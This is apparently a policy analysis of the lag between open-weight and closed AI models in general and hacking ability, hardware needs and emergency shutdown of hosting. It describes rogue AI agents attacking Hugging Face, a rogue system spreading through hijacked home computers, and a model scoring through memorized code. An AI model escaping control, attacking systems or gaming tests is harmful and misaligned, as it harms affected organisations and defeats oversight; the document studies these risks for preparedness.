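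The four-month figure from May 2026 covers January 1 to May 28 and comes from a different procedure. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To allow for noise, it resampled the benchmark results many times and recalculated every score. An open-weight model counted as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5 percent of these recalculations.

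This test is generous because a model can pass it even if it is probably the weaker of the two. When Epoch required the best estimate for the open-weight model to be higher, the lag rose to six months. Epoch made no such allowance when it calculated the eight-point gap. It likens that gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

The rise from three months to four is not good evidence that open-weight models are falling further behind. Four months is well within the earlier interval, and the two figures are based on different periods and rules.

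The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American counterpart of AISI, found a longer general lag for one strong model. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when Z.ai released it on June 16, and its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, in December.

CAISI borrowed its method from the statistics of school exams. It gives each model i an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability

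pᵢⱼ = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

It then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 15 benchmarks. On its charts, 400 points of ability multiply the odds of success by ten, so if one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points stronger would solve it about 91 percent of the time. The method can compare models that were not all tested on the same benchmarks. But it assumes that a single number describes a model's ability, so a model that is excellent at mathematics and mediocre at long programming jobs gets a score somewhere in between.

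The lag also varies by task and model size. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months for reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture, and up to a year for models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card.

### Hacking skill

AISI's range of four to seven months comes from two kinds of test. The first consists of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro was level with Claude Opus 4.5, a lag of five months.

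The second kind is a simulated attack on a whole network. The main exercise, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. Overall, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was already behind the frontier of hacking skill when it was released, so V4-Pro trailed the frontier by more than seven months on this exercise.

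AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such exercises. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because one step is too hard or because it loses track of a long plan. AISI measured a gap of six to ten months in 2025, and the evidence that it has since narrowed comes from only two newer models.

CAISI, like AISI, places GLM-5.2's hacking skill at the level of Opus 4.6. CAISI therefore finds a shorter lag for hacking (four months) than for general ability (six months). Epoch's figures suggest the reverse, so it is unclear which lag is shorter.

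Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, used 291 hacking tasks and ten security professionals to estimate models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert needs for a task that the model completes half the time. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that open-weight models trailed the frontier by about 5.7 months. The frontier's horizon has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so open-weight models could handle tasks about half as long. Lyptus measured a horizon of roughly three hours for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which implies about an hour and a half for the best open-weight models.

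### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

All these estimates describe past lags, and AISI warned that its result did not predict how soon open-weight models would match the large jumps made by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Two open-weight models released that summer provide some evidence of how soon.

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16 and planned to release the weights by July 27. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model reached step 17 of the exercise "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the exercise once in ten attempts. Krikorian cites figures, apparently from the same exercise, in which Mythos Preview had completed it three times in ten and GPT-5.5 twice. If one success counts as catching up, Kimi K3 was only about three months behind. One success is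 thin evidence, but Kimi K3 could still be as capable as Mythos Preview at this exercise, since a model that succeeds 30 percent of the time would succeed at most once in ten attempts about 15 percent of the time.

Kimi K3 was clearly weaker on a second test, ExploitBench. This test gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs, and measures how far it gets toward a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. Kimi K3 did not reach the most serious stage, running its own code on the target, for any of the flaws, while the best models reached it for 20 on average. The two institutes did not convert these results into a lag in months. They had only one benchmark for estimating Kimi K3's overall skill, so that estimate is more uncertain than those for other models.

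Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company held the weights back for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. This model's lag is therefore half a month longer when measured to the release of its weights, the date that matters for a halt.

When Anthropic tested both models on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). The difference is too small to show that either model is better, so on this skill the open-weight model caught up in about four months. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, conclude that people can now use models like Mythos Preview outside any developer's control. They work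 for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but a company would normally prefer to say that its rivals are far behind.

Other testers found a longer lag for the same model. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier on Epoch's index of hacking skill. If that lag is counted back from the model's release in August, GLM-5.3 matches Opus 4.6 in February and falls well short of Mythos Preview. The two results would agree if the lag is instead counted back from Epoch's publication in October, because GLM-5.3 would then be roughly level with Mythos Preview.

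Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking ability, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 attack scenarios in which each stage depends on the one before. The model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that closed models had already gone through the same progression, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. That suggests a lag of up to eight months, and less if GLM-5.3 is already stronger than GPT-5.2 was.

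### Why the gap may be wider than it looks

Developers can tune a model to do well on published tests by training it on similar problems, and copies of the questions may also get into the training data. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers optimize harder for public ones.

Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability fell between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would mean a lag of two months at most. CAISI found it only six percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real software problems. But on PortBench, a test CAISI wrote and has not published, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. CAISI also judged GLM-5.2 significantly weaker on a new coding benchmark than Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Tuning for public tests may not explain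 the whole difference, since PortBench involves rewriting entire programs in another language and may be better at separating strong models from weaker ones.

A comparison across 17 benchmarks also shows open-weight models trailing closed ones. It measured the time from when a closed model first passed a score threshold to when an open-weight model did, with thresholds usually set five percentage points apart. In 2026 the gap was roughly four to six months on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months on the eight private ones, so the public tests understated it by almost a factor of two. The gap had grown since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, whereas AISI found a shrinking gap in hacking. The comparison rests on only about 110 threshold crossings, some of the older scores came from the models' developers, and several of the private benchmarks were not entirely private.

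Easy tests also hide the gap. On a set of Stanford contest problems, GLM-5.2 scored 97.8 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 95.7, so that test showed no lag. Once every model scores near the top, small differences are mostly chance. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue against measuring all models on one fixed set of benchmarks, because each benchmark belongs to a particular era. They still think that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do much of the coding and agent work that made Anthropic's revenue grow.

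Models can also score well on tests by relying on memory instead of skill. Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws planted in open-source programs, and code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80 percent of the successful runs that reviewers examined. The company had seen closed models do this too, so memorization inflates scores on both sides and may not change the lag much. Memorization cannot explain everything GLM-5.3 has done, though. Kumari reports that Anthropic's researchers used GLM-5.3 to find several previously unknown browser flaws, which it could not have memorized, and combine them into an attack that could read files on a visitor's computer.

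The largest omission is probably unreleased models. Epoch can score a model only if it has enough public benchmark results, and leading laboratories sometimes hold back their best systems for safety or competitive reasons. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April but gave it only to selected defenders. It first sold a model that strong to the public on June 9, when it released Claude Fable 5. GLM-5.3 came out about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but only two months after Fable 5. The lag would be longer still if counted from the day Anthropic finished training Mythos Preview.

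With L and k again standing for the lag between releases and the time a closed developer holds a finished model, and o for the time an open-weight developer holds its own, the technical gap is

L + k − o.

The published estimates give only L. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for at least two weeks, so o is not always zero, but outsiders rarely know either holding time. The unreleased lead could matter a great deal in an emergency. An unreleased model was behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, and no lag based on public releases would have counted it.

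### Why the gap may be narrower than it looks

Testers may underestimate an open-weight model through poor elicitation, which is the choice of its instructions, its tools and how much computing it may use. CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics and found that scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. On tests where the leading models are only a few points apart, a tester who didn't know about the prompt would have reported a gap that wasn't there. AISI made no special effort to optimize the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

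Faulty hosting can have the same effect. To keep the questions secret, anyone who runs a private benchmark on a Chinese model may use another company's servers instead of the developer's own service. If those servers run the model slightly wrong, its score falls. This mostly affects the private benchmarks where open-weight models look weakest. CAISI avoided this problem with GLM-5.2 by running the weights on its own cloud servers and checking that it could reproduce Z.ai's published results on two benchmarks.

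Testers also tend to give each model the same number of tokens, which favors the expensive ones. At list prices, AISI's network exercise cost about $85 per run with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so someone could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus 4.5 run. A larger token budget can make a large difference. GPT-5.3-Codex's time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when Lyptus allowed ten million tokens instead of two million. Running V4-Pro 70 times would help if it succeeded occasionally, but not if it always failed at the same step.

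Closed models have filters that block many hacking requests, which would lower their test scores and make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are. CAISI switched those filters off when it measured ability.

### Which estimate suits which emergency

The table gives the main estimates. The four-month figure for complete attacks and the eight-month figure for staged attacks come from comparing release dates, not from a lag that the testers calculated.

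| What the tests measure | Lag in months | Date of estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General capability, 2023 to 2025 | 3.5 (1.1 to 5.3) | October 2025 | Epoch AI |
| General capability, January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 under the stricter rule | May 2026 | Epoch AI |
| General capability, GLM-5.2 | 6 | July 2026 | CAISI |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly | about 7 | September 2026 | Epoch AI |
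| Short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 | 4 | July 2026 | AISI |
| Hacking benchmarks combined, GLM-5.2 | 4 | July 2026 | CAISI |
| Length of hacking task | 5.7 | Spring 2026 | The Decoder |
| Long network attacks, GLM-5.2 | almost 7 | July 2026 | AISI |
| Complete attacks on a browser component, GLM-5.3 | about 4 | September 2026 | Kumari |
| Hacking benchmarks combined, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 | October 2026 | Barry |
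| Staged attack scenarios, GLM-5.3 | up to 8 | October 2026 | Help Net Security |

AISI's figure of almost seven months best suits an emergency in which an AI system acts alone for hours or days, because its network exercise tests the long, unaided work that a rogue agent would need to do. Epoch's hacking index and Irregular's scenarios give similar figures. But the simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it is a better test of how models compare than of what they could do to a real company. Kimi K3's one complete run is a reason to plan for a lag of less than seven months.

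A four-month lag is the safer assumption if the danger lies in a single skill, such as writing an attack on a browser, because a person can do the planning, which is where open-weight models are weakest.

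## Which open-weight models run outside data centers

Most of these lags are for very large models that almost nobody can run at home. Anyone can download Kimi K3, but running it requires machines with enough memory to hold it. Smaller open-weight models run on a gaming computer or a laptop. An authority that shuts down data centers can therefore interrupt much of the use of the very large models, but would hardly affect the smaller ones.

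### How much memory a model needs

The memory that a model's weights occupy is

number of weights × bytes per weight.

Developers have usually published weights at 16 bits each. Quantizing a model to 4 bits limits each weight to 16 different values and shrinks the file to a quarter of its size. Careful rounding to 4 bits usually reduces quality only slightly, but the loss grows with fewer bits.

Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion weights in a 4-bit format, which comes to 1.4 terabytes, or the memory of 44 gaming cards with 32 gigabytes each. Hyperstack, a company that rents out AI chips, measured the actual files at 1,561 gigabytes, which would take 49 cards. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, notes that Moonshot kept several parts of the model at higher precision, including the attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones. Most of the model is already at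 4 bits, so users can't shrink it to a quarter of its size, as they could by converting a 16-bit model to 4 bits.

The table applies the same arithmetic to other open-weight models. It assumes exactly 4 bits per weight and leaves out all other memory use, so the real requirements are higher.

| Model | Weights (billions) | Memory at 4 bits (gigabytes) | 32-gigabyte cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2,800 | 1,400 | 44 |
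| Qwen3.8-Max | 2,400 | 1,200 | 38 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1,700 | 850 | 27 |
| GLM-5.2 | 753 | 377 | 12 |
| OpenAI's larger open-weight model | 117 | 58 | 2 |
| A model with 40 billion weights | 40 | 20 | 1 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 27 | 13.5 | 1 |
| K2 Horizon 7B | 7 | 3.5 | 1 |

A running model also needs memory for its cache, the numbers it stores about the text it has processed so far. Epoch AI estimated the largest model that fits on one gaming card by adding up the memory for the weights (0.54 bytes each in practice), 6.6 gibibytes of cache for a text of 8,000 tokens, and two gibibytes for other software. By that estimate, Nvidia's RTX 5090, which has 32 gigabytes, could hold a model of about 40 billion weights, and the older RTX 4090, which has 24 gigabytes, could hold one of about 27 billion.

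Longer texts leave less memory for a model's weights. Epoch AI estimates that the cache for 20,000 tokens takes up about 15 gibibytes, which would leave room for only about 25 billion weights on the RTX 5090. An agent that works for hours builds up a long record of commands and results, so it would need a smaller model, a design with a more compact cache, or software that regularly shortens the record.

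### Why a large model is slow on a small machine

In a mixture-of-experts model such as Kimi K3, layers contain many small networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Kimi K3 selects 16 of 896 experts per token, so it uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights at a time, less than 4 percent. This greatly reduces computation but not storage, because the next token may need different experts.

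Speed depends largely on how fast a machine can read the active weights. At 4 bits, 104 billion active weights take up 52 gigabytes, and the machine has to read about that much for every token. A home user could keep the whole file on a disk and load experts as the model needs them. If the disk reads 10 gigabytes a second, each token takes about five seconds, and an agent writing a million tokens needs two months. Keeping the most used experts in memory would help, but probably not enough to make such an agent useful in a fast-moving attack.

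On suitable hardware, the same task takes a few hours or less. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, reports 118 tokens a second for a single user on 16 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The speed rises to 370 with a small helper model that predicts several tokens ahead for Kimi K3 to check. A million tokens would take about two hours and 20 minutes at the lower speed and 45 minutes at the higher one.

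The smallest setup vLLM suggests is a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips or eight of AMD's MI355X, and the model barely fits on the Nvidia server. With Nvidia's earlier B200, the model needs 16 chips. Moonshot recommends 64 or more, according to SemiAnalysis, presumably for serving many customers.

Users can run Kimi K3 on older chips. NVIDIA's deployment guide, *Kimi-K3*, describes running one copy of the model on 32 of the company's H200 chips. QuantTrio, a group that publishes compressed models, rounded the experts further, to 2.5 bits per weight, and says in *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* that its version runs on eight H200s. Epoch AI warns that extreme quantization tends to make a model's output significantly worse, so the compressed version may have lost some of the ability that made Kimi K3 worrying. Even if every weight were stored at 2.5 bits, the model would fill the memory of 28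 gaming cards.

### What one gaming card can run

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 could run models that matched the frontier of six to 12 months earlier. It fitted a straight line to the scores over time of the best open-weight models that would fit on such a card, and another to the frontier's scores. The open-weight line trailed the frontier's by an average of 7.4 months on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and 7.3 months on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The gap was 6.3 months on an index that the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from several benchmarks, and 12.4 months on LMArena, where people pick the better of two models' answers.

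These four results are not independent, because the index includes the other two tests. Epoch AI cautions that developers of small models are more likely to optimize them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer. The longest lag came from the only measure based on people's preferences, which fits that warning. But small models were improving faster in those ratings, by 125 points a year compared with 80 for frontier models. Someone willing to accept slow or somewhat worse answers could also fit a larger model on the card, which Epoch AI expects would shorten the lag modestly.

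Epoch AI's year-end review, *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025), concluded that any frontier capability is likely to be widely available and unrestricted in less than a year. The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion, because none of the four measurements covered hacking or long tasks done by an agent, and one of the measured lags was slightly longer than a year.

In November 2026, Epoch AI's list of research on open-weight models had no newer edition of this estimate, but small models have improved a great deal since the first one. *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (Artificial Analysis, April 2026) reported that Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B equaled GPT-5 at GPT-5's medium reasoning setting, eight months after OpenAI released GPT-5. GPT-5 performs better at higher settings, so the lag behind the frontier was probably longer than eight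 months. With quantization, Qwen3.5 27B runs on a MacBook.

The small model scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's index of agent work, compared with 46 for GPT-5 on the medium setting. But on a test that rewards correct facts and penalizes invented ones, it scored −42 and GPT-5 scored −10. A small model has less room to store facts, and longer reasoning cannot fully replace them. Having fewer stored facts could matter more for help with a biological weapon, which requires specialist knowledge, than for computer work in which an agent can look things up and test whether its commands succeed.

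By August, a newer version, Qwen 3.8 27B, seemed almost level with the largest open-weight models. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, noted that it scored one point below GLM-5.2, which has 28 times as many weights, and the August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 63 times as many. It also tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. He later described using the model offline on his laptop to build a working tool for labeling photographs from a single prompt.

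These scores allow a rough estimate of the lag. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* matches GLM-5.2 on the same index with GPT-5.4, which came out 3.4 months earlier, in March. If Qwen3.8 27B was about as good as these two models, it trailed the frontier by a little over five months in August, less than any of Epoch AI's figures from the previous year.

The result depends heavily on the test, however. Qwen3.8 27B tied with GPT-5.6 Luna on an earlier version of Artificial Analysis' index, but on a later version it scored 34 to Luna's 37 (*Qwen3.8 27B vs GPT-5.6 Luna*). The five-month figure is therefore better evidence that the home lag may be shrinking than of its true length.

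Small models also tend to reach their best scores by reasoning at length. Qwen3.5 27B generated 98 million tokens to complete Artificial Analysis's tests, which would take 23 days at 50 tokens a second, one answer at a time. That speed is plausible on a home computer. A 27-billion-weight model occupies about 15 gigabytes in practice, so a graphics card that reads 1,800 gigabytes a second could produce at most about 120 tokens a second.

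Some small models use the mixture-of-experts design to run faster. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 35B activates three billion of its 36 billion weights for each token, so a machine reads about 1.5 gigabytes instead of 18. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)*, a table from November 2026, gives it 261 points on a new scale, compared with 303 for the slower Qwen3.8 27B. In the same table, K2 Horizon 7B scores 263, more than the 254 of Google's Gemma 4 31B, which was among the best small models in April. Within about seven months, a model less than a quarter of the size, small enough for an ordinary laptop, had reached that level of performance.

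Comparisons of everyday use can make small models look even closer to the frontier. In "Intelligence per Watt", a study cited by the investor Tunguz, the best local model equaled or beat a frontier model on 71.3 percent of queries in 2025, up from 23.2 percent in 2023. But when a question is easy enough for both models, a tie is weak evidence of how they would compare on the hardest work, where a dangerous new ability would show up.

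### Forecasts for home hardware

In a 2026 talk, the engineer Ahmad Osman predicted that a model as capable as GLM-5.2 would run on one 32-gigabyte gaming card by late 2027, a forecast he called conservative (AI Engineer, 2026). He meant a future, more efficient model, since GLM-5.2 itself will not fit. Qwen3.8 27B already scored almost as high as GLM-5.2 on Artificial Analysis's August index. Either the forecast was too cautious or the index doesn't measure much of what GLM-5.2 can do. The later change in scores suggests that the second explanation is at least partly right.

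Past efficiency gains give another rough guide. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year, and attributed about a threefold yearly improvement to better algorithms. Fitting Kimi K3's ability onto one card would require shrinking its files from 1,561 gigabytes to about 20, a factor of 78. That would take about four years at a threefold improvement a year, or about two at tenfold. These estimates are only illustrations, because the study measured the cost of running models, not the memory they need, and newer designs could reduce one much faster than the other.

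A halt could also slow progress on models that people run at home. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, an article on Alibaba's August releases, describes Qwen3.8 27B as distilled from larger models that few teams can run themselves. If developers stopped training and publishing large models, they would have fewer strong new ones to distill into small ones.

### What a shutdown of commercial hosting would reach

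An emergency order could cover the companies that host open-weight models as well as the closed laboratories. Such an order would probably remove most of the capacity to run the largest models, because few users own a server with eight or more of the latest chips. It would have to cover both hosts that run a model themselves and sell its answers, and hosts that rent out chips on which customers can load any model. The first kind know which model to switch off, but the second may not know what is running.

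The second kind matters because renting is quick. Hyperstack ran Kimi K3 for $64 an hour on 32 of Nvidia's older H100 chips, which were not on vLLM's list of supported hardware. The model was ready to answer 11 minutes after the software started. Hyperstack rents out these chips and had an interest in showing that they work, but its demonstration means that an order limited to model services would leave chip rental as an easy alternative. An authority could require companies to check every customer renting 32 or more chips, but it could not sensibly require checks on everyone renting a single chip.

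Organizations with their own servers could still run the largest models during an ordered halt. The Moonshot AI model card on a site for Dell customers lists a Dell server with B300 chips as compatible, so a bank or a university could run Kimi K3 in its own building. This would allow useful work to continue, such as that of Hugging Face's responders, who analyzed the July attack with GLM-5.2 on their own hardware, but it would also allow a criminal group with its own server to keep operating. An authority would have to find each server, perhaps through sales records, and send someone to switch it off. Cloud companies in countries that refused to join the halt could also keep hosting the models.

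OpenAI's larger open-weight model belongs to a middle group that can run on a single H100 chip. In August 2025, Artificial Analysis judged it the most intelligent model that could do so (quoted in Willison, 2025). Many more research groups and small companies own one H100 than own a server that can run Kimi K3. A hosting order would reduce the use of these mid-sized models, but it would leave far more copies running than it would of Kimi K3.

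An order to stop hosting a model that fits on a gaming card would mainly inconvenience people who prefer to rent. Artificial Analysis's November table lists no commercial host for Nanbeige4.3-33B, the highest-scoring small model, so there may be no host to receive such an order.

An authority planning a halt therefore needs to know two lags. The first is the time until an open-weight model of any size matches the halted system, which Epoch AI puts at four months for general capability. The second is the time until a matching model runs on home hardware, which Epoch AI estimated in 2025 at six to 12 months and which may be about five months based on the August scores. If the halt starts on the day the system is released and covers only closed systems, people could rent a matching open-weight model after about four months. If it also covers commercial hosting, most people would have to wait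 perhaps one to eight months longer, until a matching model runs on their own machines.

Those extra months would not bring the model back under control, since its weights would already be public. Stopping commercial hosting reduces how many copies run and how fast they run, so how much it helps depends on how much computing power an incident needs.

### How many copies an incident would need

About 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. One of the tested configurations in vLLM's *Kimi K3* uses 16 Nvidia chips to handle up to 56 requests at once, so an attack that needed 700 copies of Kimi K3 working at the same time could run on 13 such setups, or 208 chips. Fewer chips might be enough, because agents spend some of their time waiting for commands to finish. But the attack would still need a noticeable amount of data center hardware, and a company that rented out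 that hardware could switch it off.

With small models, an attack on the same scale might need 700 gaming cards, one for each agent, or fewer if several agents shared a card. Few people own that many. A rogue system could try to spread through hijacked home computers, but most lack a suitable card. If one in 50 had one, the system would have to hijack 35,000 computers to run 700 agents. Those agents would still have a weaker model and have to coordinate over home internet connections.

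However, an incident need not involve hundreds of agents. A single gaming card at 50 tokens a second produces a million tokens in less than six hours, so a lone agent at home is fast enough to do harm if it is capable enough. It may also need to succeed only once. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 built working one-click attacks from Firefox security fixes that had been published but had not yet reached users, at about $1,000 per attack. The same money would rent Hyperstack's 32 chips for less than 16 hours. Once an attack program exists, ordinary software can use it against thousands of computers, and switching off the model that wrote it does not stop the attacks.

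GLM-5.3 is much too large to run on a gaming card, so a timely order to stop hosting it could prevent some attacks of this kind. It is unknown when a model that runs on a home computer could write them. Epoch AI's estimate of how far home models lag behind the frontier is based on exam questions, a general index and people's ratings of answers, and small models could be much further behind on a long hacking task.

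## Whether danger depends on a fixed capability or on distance from the frontier

Small models keep improving, so a home computer may eventually run one that can hack as well as GLM-5.3. People who expect this disagree about whether it would be an emergency, because they disagree about what makes a model dangerous.

If danger begins at a fixed level of ability, a model that can help a novice make smallpox is dangerous no matter what other models exist when it appears. Open-weight models will reach that level as long as they keep improving, and their lag behind the frontier only affects when. If danger is relative, it depends on how far a model trails the systems that defenders use. By the time the model's weights are public, defenders may have fixed the weaknesses it would have exploited, so it may never cause an emergency.

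Let O be the ability of the best open-weight model and F the ability of the best model of any kind. On the fixed reading, an emergency becomes possible once

O ≥ D,

where D is the dangerous level. On the relative reading, it is possible only while

F − O < m,

where m is the lead that defenders need. If open-weight and closed models improve at the same pace, O eventually passes D, but the gap between F and O never shrinks. Two people can therefore agree on the size of the lag and still disagree about whether a released model will ever be an emergency.

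*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) offers a simple model that supports part of each reading. In the model, a given training budget buys more performance over time as chips become cheaper and training methods improve, so the cost of reaching any given performance falls. Training a program to classify images with 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. But the same improvements let large developers get more from their bigger budgets. A large developer reaches a new capability first, then a mid-sized company, then an individual, and by that time the large developer has moved well beyond it. Publishing a model's weights skips these stages, because everyone who downloads them gets the capability without paying to train the model.

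The leader's advantage can disappear if performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, leaving the leaders almost no room to improve while others caught up. If a dangerous skill has a similar ceiling, an open-weight model will eventually be about as good at it as any closed one. Defenders could still run more copies, as Pilz and colleagues note, but they could no longer count on having the better model.

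Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, treats hacking and biological weapons as dangers that depend on a fixed capability. She argues that policies aimed at the frontier can concentrate on a few very expensive systems, while policies aimed at a fixed capability must cover more people every year. Suppose bomb-makers needed less and less uranium, until the traces in ordinary soil were enough. Inspectors would then have to watch everyone with a large plot of land. Toner concludes that trying to indefinitely prevent a dangerous AI capability from spreading would be invasive and would fail.

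### Time to prepare

Toner instead proposes using the period between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide spread, which she calls an "adaptation buffer". During this period, governments and companies know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. AISI makes the same point about hacking, describing the lag as "preparation time" for defenders who have access to the best closed systems. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), which predates the current models, had already urged governments and companies to work on adapting society as well as on changing the models.

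One way to connect the two readings is to compare the lag L with a, the time defenders need to turn a new frontier ability into working protection. If a is shorter than L, defenders are ready in time, and the relative reading describes the situation well. If a is longer, people are exposed for a − L months, so a six-month lag and a ten-month adaptation time mean four months of exposure for each new ability. If the frontier keeps producing new dangerous abilities, defenders may never catch up. For some dangers no protection may exist, and then the fixed reading is right.

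Toner says the period of preparation can be lengthened in two ways, by delaying the spread of a capability or by predicting it earlier. She thought preparation for AI help with known pathogens should already have begun in 2025, because OpenAI's own tests suggested that its models would soon give novices meaningful help. Predicting a capability earlier has fewer drawbacks than delaying its spread, because it gives defenders more time without keeping any model from the public.

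*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by Concordia AI and Z.ai, turns the relative reading into a rule for developers. A release crosses the threshold when the risk from the model's abilities, its possible users and the places where they might run it exceeds what society can absorb. The same weights can therefore be too dangerous one year and acceptable the next. But societies differ in how well they can absorb harm, and published weights reach all of them at once. A developer who judges a release by the defenses of a rich country with a good cybersecurity agency may be exposing a poorer country without one.

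The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current efforts to build such resilience as uneven and largely untested. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a study of open-weight policy, societies have a narrow window to prepare while the threats are comparatively limited. Neither supports assuming that defenders will be ready just because they had some months' notice.

### Software can be repaired, slowly

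Hacking best supports the view that danger depends on a model's distance from the frontier. A defender with a stronger model can search a program for flaws before attackers do, and once everyone has installed a fix, attackers cannot exploit the flaw even if their model can still find it.

The best evidence comes from Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of large American technology companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared these companies with Chinese and Russian ones that had no access. The companies with access more than doubled their disclosures of flaws relative to the others and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, because the companies disclosed many more flaws while the number exploited did not change.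 Mosk found no evidence that attackers exploited the additional flaws.

That is encouraging, because disclosing a flaw can also tell attackers where to look. But until GLM-5.3 came out, nobody could download a model of comparable skill, so the result is better evidence of what happens while defenders are well ahead than of what happens afterward. American companies may also have differed from the Chinese and Russian ones in ways unrelated to the model. Companies outside the project benefited somewhat, since independent researchers paid to find flaws reported about half as many in the participants' code and more in everyone else's.

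Finding flaws helps only if someone repairs them. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models repair work as a queue. A team that can fix 50 flaws a month and normally receives 40 can keep up. If an AI model raises the number received to 100, the backlog grows by 50 a month and reaches 300 after half a year. Overload also makes the team worse at deciding which flaws are urgent. Open-source maintainers were already in this position in May, when most of the flaws Anthropic had reported were still unpatched.

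A second mathematical model, in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), has a different bottleneck. The number of attackers exploiting a flaw grows until someone discovers and patches it. In one version, the expected number of attacks stays finite only if this growth is slower than both discovery and patching. In the paper's numerical example, AI speeds up both attack and defense. Patching becomes fast enough but discovery does not, so the expected number of attacks goes from finite to infinite. Neither model is based on enough real data to show which step is slower in practice, and the answer probably differs between organizations.

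*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) predicts that some organizations will stay slower than others. Leading companies have strong reasons to adopt AI defenses on their own, but defenders as a whole often adopt new tools later than attackers. For large cloud companies, *a* may already be shorter than *L*, but *a* could be years for a small water utility.

Defenders might also keep up with attackers without a stronger model. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) cites 23 contests between AI agents, in which the defending agents patched 54.3 percent of the flaws and the attackers gained initial access through 28.3 percent. But when the defenders also had to keep their systems available and prevent every intrusion, the difference was no longer statistically significant. A real hospital has to meet both conditions, so the stricter result is more relevant. It suggests that attackers and defenders with similar tools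 are roughly matched, which is much less reassuring than the defensive lead that the relative reading assumes.

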